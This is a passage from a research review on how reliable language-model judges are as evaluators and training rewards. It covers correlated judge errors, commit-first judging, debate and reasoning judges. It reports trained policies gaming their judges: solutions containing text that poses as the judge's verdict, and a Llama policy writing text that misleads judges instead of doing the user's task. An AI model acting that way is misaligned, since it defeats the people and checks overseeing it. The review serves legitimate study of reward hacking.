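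Most judges' choices improved on the greedy answer for instruction following, improved on it less for mathematics, and were worse than it for code. Larger judges did better at mathematics but not at code. On two mathematics datasets, no judge reliably beat a majority vote. The small specialised judges were better at assessing instruction following than a Llama model of similar size that had not been trained to judge, but worse at assessing code, so here too, training to judge made models worse at some tasks.

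These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at code. The study also found that comparing answers in pairs generally worked better than rating them one at a time, because judges gave so many answers the top mark. That finding will probably hold for longer. Comparing every pair among ten candidates takes 45 judgments instead of ten.

### From benchmark score to training results

Benchmark accuracy is a weaker guide to training results. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, so above a modest benchmark score, a higher one made little difference. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results because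 their base model or training prompts differed from those of the model being trained. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any decline later in training.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch between accuracy and results the "proxy gap" and argues that a benchmark should be checked against both best-of-N and PPO.

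One reason for the gap is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that in reinforcement learning some mistakes do no harm and others help. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes an output up or down in proportion to

probability of the output × (its score − the current average score)

Suppose the average score is 0.3. A mediocre output scores 0.6 and has a 30% probability, and an excellent one scores 1 and has a 1% probability. The upward push is 0.09 for the mediocre output and 0.007 for the excellent one, so training may settle on the mediocre output for a long time. If the judge wrongly gave the mediocre output a score of 0, training would make it less likely and might reach the excellent one sooner.

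Overrating a very rare output does little harm at first, because training reinforces it only slightly. But the researchers' guarantee requires the output to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so the guarantee offers little protection in long training runs. They also designed accuracy measures that give harmful mistakes more weight. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

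### Specialized metrics on their own tasks

A broad judge may also be less accurate than a metric built for the task. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) added the 2022 version of CometKiwi, a translation metric with only 550 million parameters, to the judges tested on difficult translation pairs from a multilingual version of RewardBench. The benchmark's creators had left it out. The table shows how often each judge chose the translation that people had rated higher.

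| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

The small metric was the worst judge of translations into English, and its average was about four points below GPT-4o's. But it was clearly the best judge of translations into Chinese and nearly the best for German, which shows that a benchmark containing only general-purpose judges can make a task look harder than it is.

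Gehrmann's other test favours specialization more strongly. The task was to decide whether an article supports its summary, and the test used 7,793 examples with human judgments. A metric trained on other examples from the same dataset had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts. No general language model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded 0.50. The metric had an advantage because its training examples showed how these annotators applied the instructions, whereas the language models had only the instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of summaries, compared with 73% for human annotators, so the two models probably rely on similar features of the text.

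No system had optimized its translations or summaries against the metrics in these tests. In the 2025 translation competition, one entrant had trained against a metric related to CometKiwi, and GPT-4.1's scores agreed with the human raters far better than CometKiwi's did. A specialized metric can judge ordinary outputs more accurately than a generalist model but still be the worse choice once a system has learned to score well on it.

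## Judges of mathematics and code that see no correct answer

In mathematics and programming, researchers can hide the correct answer or the unit tests from a judge and use them only to check the outcome. This lets them test how well the judge holds up when a system optimizes against it. Two studies did this with general-purpose language models as reference-free judges, which see the problem and a candidate answer but no reference solution. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a larger judge, a judge from another company or a panel of judges would catch the errors that fool one judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained models against eight judges to find out what makes a judge harder to exploit.

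### Self-play on grade-school problems

In Zhou's main experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B graded its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and accepted or rejected every answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. The table gives the results on 1,319 new problems, with the figures after training averaged over three runs.

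| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Training increased the gap by 0.23, but most of it existed before training because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers.

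The wrong answers that passed after training contained ordinary working with an arithmetic mistake and were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so the model hadn't learned a trick such as flattering the grader. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the solution instead of for passing the judge, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap hardly moved. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method. However, with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both generator and judge, three of five runs showed similar inflation and two showed none.

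### What limits the gap

Suppose a share a of answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. Its pass rate is at + (1 − a)f. Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that pass and the second counts correct answers that fail. Before training, these were 0.791 × 0.651 and 0.209 × 0.036, and their difference is the 0.507 in the table. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, and it reaches that value only if the judge accepts everything.

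Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by requiring the model to return a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format, with its reasoning mode switched off. Without these restrictions, the same model solves 93% of these problems. Low accuracy leaves many wrong answers for the judge to accept, so the effect in this setup is close to its largest. The next table compares this setup with others in which the generator was more accurate.

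| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | 1 − accuracy | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

A poor judge can produce a small gap. In the third row, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers, and the gap was small only because few answers were wrong.

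The bound is a falsifiable prediction, as Zhou presents it, only if a is the accuracy before training. If a is the current accuracy, the bound always holds, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. With a fixed before training, the bound could fail if training lowers accuracy, as it sometimes did in Wang's experiments. One small model fell from 33% correct to 2% while its judge came to accept nearly every answer. The gap was about 0.98, above the 0.67 that the starting accuracy would have allowed.

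### Errors that fool other judges

Zhou then gave the self-trained model's answers to judges that were not used in the training. Of the three runs, the table shows the one with the mildest results.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 94% |
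| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training than before, including judges from other companies and a judge more than three times the generator's size. On 117 questions, all three judges in the panel accepted the new wrong answer although none had accepted the old one.

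Even when all three judges had to approve an answer, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers and rejected more than a third of correct ones. If 20% of the answers being judged are correct, an answer that all three judges approve is correct only about 23% of the time.

With the panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which Zhou had kept out of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

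Errors don't always transfer so well between judges. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled one judge during training and showed them to Llama-3.2-3B. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge fooled Llama hardly more than ordinary wrong answers did, while those that had fooled larger Qwen judges fooled it modestly more. This may be because a weak judge can be fooled through flaws specific to it, while a better judge is fooled only by answers that are more convincing in general.

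### Why judges fail together

Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a solution scores how plausible an answer looks, and that different models find the same things plausible. As an invented example, suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge alone accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. But all three accept 73% of the plausible ones (0.9³) and almost none of the rest, so together they accept 36.5% of all wrong answers. If training makes nine in ten wrong answers plausible, that figure rises to 66%.

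In general, let qᵢ(s) be the chance that judge i accepts a wrong answer with plausibility s. If every qᵢ rises with s, then

average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ (average of q₁) × (average of q₂) × (average of q₃)

so a unanimous panel accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges would. Zhou extends this to majority votes and to any other rule under which an extra approval never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Whatever the rule, more plausible errors pass more often.

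The argument assumes that plausibility is the only thing the judges all respond to, and that nothing else separates right answers from wrong ones. The translation ensembles that beat single metrics avoided this problem by combining metrics that make different mistakes.

Shared errors also explain less of the main result than Zhou's account suggests. Independent judges with the same error rates would have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers, while the actual panel accepted 55%. The panel failed mostly because two of its three members each accepted more than 90% of wrong answers. Errors were more strongly correlated on programming problems. Before any training against the judge, a panel of three accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate for independent judges. That was still lower than the 26% accepted by its strictest member.

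Tests of larger panels gave similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges by the usual formula for correlated votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of this gap in any of four datasets, even when the weighting used the correct labels. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, since the sample deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. However, the panel also failed to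 beat its best member in a test with pairs of chatbot answers.

Taking several votes from the same model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small Qwen3 model instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. In the same paper, mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent.

Different judges can wrongly reject the same answers as well as wrongly accept the same ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for abstaining. Models trained with a lenient judge never learned to abstain, so the researchers raised the threshold for acceptance. At a strict setting, one judge rejected 11 of the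 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, the model trained with that judge then abstained on 98% of the former capitals it could name before training. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers and caused nearly the same loss, which was not visible in overall accuracy or the abstention rate.

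Yue and Vance also found that wrongly rewarded answers to individual questions rarely affected answers to new questions, while preferences about a kind of question or a form of answer did. This fits the mathematics results, because a model can reuse a confident style of working on any problem, but not a wrong date for one event.

### Sixteen programs per problem

Zhou also tested selection without training. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning enabled, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems and judged them itself. Programs counted as correct if they passed hidden unit tests. Such tests can also pass wrong programs, but the judge never saw the tests, so selection could not directly exploit their gaps.

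With 16 programs per problem to choose from instead of one, the judge's approval of its choices rose from roughly 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between approval and success on the tests therefore grew from 0.20 to 0.588.

Much of that rise is automatic, because the judge accepts or rejects each program and is more likely to accept at least one when there are more of them. The growing gap means that the judge's approval becomes a worse estimate of quality as the pool grows, and that its choices were barely better than random ones. It doesn't mean that selection did harm, and true success even rose slightly.

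The small gain is still surprising. In a separate check on single programs, this judge accepted 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. If all the problems were equally hard and the judge were equally reliable on each, choosing among accepted programs would have raised success to about 46%. The likely explanation is either that the generator solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so the choice of program rarely mattered, or that the judge was much worse at comparing programs for the same problem than at telling easy problems from hard ones.

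Other judges of the same 1,920 programs gave very different gaps. With 16 candidates, the gap was 0.378 for Qwen3-8B and 0.522 for Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.1-8B's gap rose from −0.106 to 0.722 when Zhou replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one. It could hardly distinguish correct programs from wrong ones with either instruction, so the wording mostly determined how readily it accepted programs.

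### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a subset of 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the candidate answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate dropped to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout. Hiding the candidate until the judge had answered worked equally well, with the judge accepting about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones on the full test set.

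Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which the candidate influences the judge's supposedly independent solution. The judge's own ability gives a way to detect this. A judge that accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, which requires it to be wrong. Hence

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is measured on the problems that the candidate got wrong. Here the limit is about 7%. A judge that accepts 72% of wrong answers can't be comparing them with solutions it reached independently.

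How far the real rate falls below the limit depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Pairs of more accurate models did so more often. A judge that gets 30% of such questions wrong, and chooses the same option 60% of the time when both models are wrong, would accept 18% of wrong answers. Problems with open numerical answers allow more different wrong answers, which helps to explain Zhou's 1.2%.

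Some of the improvement attributed to the judge committing to its own answer first may come from having more room to reason, rather than from reduced anchoring. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation, so it probably gave a verdict before doing much reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048 tokens. A comparison with equal token budgets would show whether the extra room contributed.

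When a problem has a single answer, the method accepts only candidates whose final answer matches the judge's, so an accepted candidate is right exactly when the judge is. A developer choosing among candidates could therefore skip them and return the judge's answer. Committing first is more useful for auditing another model or as a training reward. When Zhou used the hidden-candidate version as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The reward prevented exploitation, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

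### When the judge's own answer is wrong

On the programming problems, committing first helped only judges that could solve them. The table gives the judge–truth gap with 16 candidates, all from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Judge | Ordinary judging | Committing first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 |

The smallest judge got most of its own solutions wrong, and comparing candidates with them made its verdicts worse. Increasing the judge's size beyond 8 billion parameters brought little further improvement. Zhou got similar results by requiring the judge to commit to a complete program instead of a sketch of the algorithm.

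Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small Python tasks in 12 rounds of eight programs each. The two best programs from each round seeded the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged with a widely used evaluation tool set up as its documentation recommends. Hidden tests measured correctness.

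One task was to merge overlapping or touching time intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests, because they also merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge identified the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before scoring, no program in either run scored that high and failed the hidden tests for this reason.

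On a second task, parsing written durations, the number of wrong programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. In one run, the final programs had an average score of 0.99 but passed 0.667 of the hidden tests, the same share as the judge's solution. The other two tasks were so easy that there was no gap between scores and hidden test results under ordinary judging.

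A wrong committed solution acts like a wrong answer key, and strong models also follow wrong answer keys. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro graded students' physics answers with a deliberately false solution provided. They gave some correct answers almost no marks because these differed from the false solution, but still roughly ranked good answers above bad ones.

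Gozel proposes a quick check before using the method: having the judge solve a few tasks and running hidden tests on its solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once in three attempts and never solved the duration task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task every time, and only four of 96 programs fooled it under ordinary judging. Ability on the particular task therefore mattered more than general ability.

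The check predicted the outcomes less well than Gozel suggests. The judge committed to one solution per run, so with a success rate of one in three it should usually have failed on the interval task. It succeeded in both runs, perhaps by luck. Four tasks with one or two runs each are too few to establish how reliable the check is. Gozel may also have a commercial interest in the findings, having begun to found a company that assesses automated evaluators. Gozel also examined the default settings of eight evaluation tools. The method makes sense for 24 of the configurations, but none of them used it. Nine included an instruction to work through the problem with the candidate already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's experiment.

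### Adding a critic

Debate is another way to give a judge information it lacks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. Without a critic, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions included text that posed as the judge's own verdict.

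In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Without a word limit, the critic won nearly every argument by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Even with a limit of up to 150 words, critics raised trivial objections about wording, and they invented quotations when the judge was weaker. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critic, led to faster reward hacking than showing it one. Direct comparison can help a judge choose from a fixed pair, but that advantage apparently doesn't always hold during training.

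### Judge ability or the gap between models

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the model it is training. To study this, they turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to 50 words. The solver then exploited the judge faster, but letting the solver rebut the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

Wang distinguishes two explanations for results of this kind. In the gap account, exploitation depends on the judge's ability relative to that of the generator, which reinforcement learning papers call the policy. In the judge account, the judge's own ability determines how fast and how far exploitation goes. Kenton and colleagues' experiment fits both accounts, because weakening a judge while keeping the generator the same lowers both the judge's ability and its lead over the generator. Separating the accounts requires comparing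 judges that differ in ability but have a similar lead over their generators.

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems for 150 to 250 steps. At each step, a generator wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and training favoured the answers that the judge scored above the average for the same problem. The judge answered yes or no, without any reasoning, to whether the final answer was correct, and the reward came from the probability it gave to "yes".

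Before training, Wang set a threshold at which each judge accepted 80% of correct answers. If f₀ is the share of wrong answers above that threshold at the start and f is the share later on, then

depth = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

A depth of 0 means the judge is no more lenient towards wrong answers than before, and a depth of 1 means it accepts all of them. The table gives the depth over steps 101 to 150 and the typical number of steps before the depth reached one half. "Judge accuracy" is the judge's AUC before training, which is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

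| Judge | Generator | Judge accuracy (AUC) | Steps to half fooled | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 39 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 19 | 0.99 |
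| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 30 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 21 | 0.97 |

The generator tended to fool more accurate judges less deeply. The rank correlation between judge accuracy and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each of the three families with more than one size, the generator fooled the larger judge less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

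Every judge was vulnerable, and even Qwen2.5-7B ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers. One of these answers correctly works out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the debate experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Wang's results are consistent with this hypothesis, but they are a weak test of it because the judges were small and couldn't reason before answering.

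### The correct-answer control

None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, averaged over runs. Either poor judging or too little training could explain this, so Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger generator improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its earlier lack of progress. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its flat results under the better judges may not be due to the judging. Poor judging does appear to explain its worst declines, since its accuracy fell from 33% to 9% under one judge and to 2% under another, but finished at 32% with the reward for correct answers.

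Accuracy on the training problems rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 24% to 39%, which a developer could mistake for learning. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the generators' random samples had mostly become more like their single most likely answer, which was correct no more often than before. The same thing happened in the early steps of training on correct answers.

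### Why 12 pairings can't settle the dispute

Wang measures the gap as logit(judge's AUC) − logit(generator's accuracy), where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). The gap is 1.69 − (−0.71), or 2.40, for the small generator with Qwen2.5-3B, and 1.49 for the large generator with Qwen2.5-7B. The generator half fooled the first judge in 26 steps and the second in 90. If the gap determined how quickly this happened, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. The result was similar for a second pair that Wang had also chosen before running the experiments, with 19 steps against 37.

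These comparisons count against the simplest gap account, but the wider data are inconclusive. Depth had a correlation of −0.69 with judge accuracy and −0.30 with the gap, a difference of −0.38 with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. For the speed of exploitation, the corresponding interval runs from 0.00 to 0.91. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the pairings as independent, when many share a judge or a generator.

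More pairings of the same kind would be of limited help in telling the two explanations apart. With two generators, the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale minus one of two constants, so the explanations make nearly the same predictions. AUC also depends on the generator. Each judge that Wang paired with both generators was less accurate on the larger one's answers, presumably because the larger generator's mistakes were harder to spot. Judge accuracy therefore already includes some of the effect that the gap account describes.

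The experiments also provide little evidence about judges weaker than the model they oversee, the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its generator. It came from a different model family and was only slightly weaker at the task, solving 58.5% of the test problems compared with the generator's 61%. The generator fooled this judge no sooner than it fooled a judge of the generator's own size. A clearer test would pair each of several generators with weaker and stronger judges from its own family, measuring ability by how many problems each model can solve.

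## Reasoning judges used as a training reward

Wang's judges answered yes or no without reasoning, on problems with known correct answers. Most requests to a chatbot have no such answer, so training on them depends entirely on a judge's scores. A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from DeepSeek-GRM's) tested this by training judges with and without reasoning and using each one as a reward.

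### One gold judge and its imitators

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model stood in for human preference. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights and written reasoning are open to researchers. It scored, from 0 to 9, about 164,000 answers to a wide range of prompts.

Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then learned to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, limited to 8 billion parameters because of their cost, first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, which is called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of

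1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

for a valid score and −1 for an invalid one. A judge that gave 6 where the gold judge gave 9 would earn 0.89. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output properly. The share of malformed outputs fell from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. As in Wang's experiments, training compared eight answers to each prompt. The reward was the judge's expected score, which was used to avoid ties. For example, if a judge gave a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the reward was 7.4. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

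### Similar agreement, different training results

After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges showed similar agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 answers. Liu and colleagues measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

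During training, policies exploited every non-reasoning judge. Most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell sharply. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the largest judge. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

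Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, declined, though less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

If the experiment had ended with these scores, it would have been strong evidence that reasoning protects a judge from exploitation.

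### How the policies earned their high scores

The researchers inspected about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy wrote text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be, instead of doing what the user had asked. The gold judge's instructions already required very low marks for text crafted to win a high score. Rewriting the instructions to target this behaviour didn't help.

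The deception also worked on a judge not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, after the usual style adjustment.

Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge to compare two answers instead of scoring one. The reward for each answer was the share of the other answers to the same prompt that it beat. These comparisons made training take about six times as long, so the researchers tried the method only with the Llama policy. As with the judges that scored single answers, the gold-judge score collapsed for the policy trained with a non-reasoning pairwise judge, while the policy trained with a reasoning judge raised its score by deceiving the gold judge.

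| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The hard prompts are mostly programming and mathematics questions, and only the pairwise version of the policy did well on them. The deception learned from the scoring judge therefore carried over to some tasks much better than to others. How well it carried over also depended on the policy, as the two Qwen policies trained with scoring judges did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. The researchers attribute this to differences between the base models.

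Checking the Llama policy with a larger judge, a judge from another company or a popular benchmark would have shown the same apparent success.

### What each change to the judge did

Liu and colleagues varied the scoring judges to find out why only some policies gained under the gold judge. The last column below describes the policies' scores from the gold judge. For the best-scoring policies, these scores reflect deception as well as any real improvement.

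| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Declined more severely |
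| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |

Without distillation, the 4-billion-parameter judge lost less than one point of agreement, but policies trained with it no longer improved. The judge therefore had to learn how the gold judge reasoned, as reasoning alone was not enough. Two papers from a month earlier suggest why training on correct verdicts may be insufficient. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found that a judge whose reasons match reference reasons tends to train better policies, even after accounting for verdict accuracy. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training on verdicts alone made judges' reasons less consistent with human ones. Rewarding the reasons as well raised consistency from 25% to 37%.

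The rubrics, which were lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt, raised the agreement of an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9. They added only two points after fine-tuning and did not stop the exploitation. This is evidence against the idea that criteria tailored to each prompt make a judge robust, although a judge that wrote out how each answer met the criteria might have used them better.

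The three effort levels averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning came with higher agreement, so their effects are hard to separate. But the medium-effort judge agreed with the gold judge as well as the smaller high-effort judge did, and the policies trained with it seem to have gained less.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges are difficult to compare at equal computation. Sampling a non-reasoning judge repeatedly would add nothing, because the reward already averages over all its possible scores. A much larger non-reasoning judge would make the comparison fairer, but the experiment only tested judges up to 14 billion parameters. Within that range, larger judges delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. This roughly matches Wang's finding on grade-school mathematics that policies fooled larger judges from the same family to a lesser degree.

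The study provides little evidence about breadth, since all the fine-tuned judges were trained on the same varied prompts. The closest test used the untuned Qwen3-4B, a generalist with no special knowledge of the gold judge's preferences, as a reasoning judge. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores improved little. Being general-purpose and able to reason therefore didn't make it a good reward.

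### When the gold standard is also a model

The model of shared errors from the translation section also helps explain the reversal. Here the gold judge's score is Q + C, where Q is true quality and C is the gold judge's error. The training judge's score is Q + C + U, where U is any further error of its own. A policy can raise its training score by raising any of the three terms. If it raises U and quality suffers, the gold score falls and the researchers notice. But raising C can increase both scores even when quality falls. For example, a change that lowers Q by 3 and raises C by 5 increases both scores by 2.

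Distillation brings the training judge closer to the gold judge, which reduces U but doesn't change C. On this reading, the distilled reasoning judges copied the gold judge so well that the policies ended up exploiting the gold judge's own weaknesses, and they were no better than the other judges at resisting exploitation. Liu and colleagues didn't measure U and C separately, but this account fits both the need for distillation and the outputs they read.

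A fall in a gold model's score is therefore better evidence of a real change in quality than a rise. The collapse of the policies trained with non-reasoning judges almost certainly reflects worse answers. The other policies' gains could have been real or false, and only reading the outputs showed which. A second model judge helps only if it doesn't share C, and GPT-4.1 evidently shared too much of it to help.

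The same problem affects earlier experiments that used a gold model. In experiments where the gold model's score rose and then fell, such as Gao and colleagues' work, the fall probably reflects a real decline in quality, but the rise may overstate the improvement.

### A scaling study with the opposite ranking

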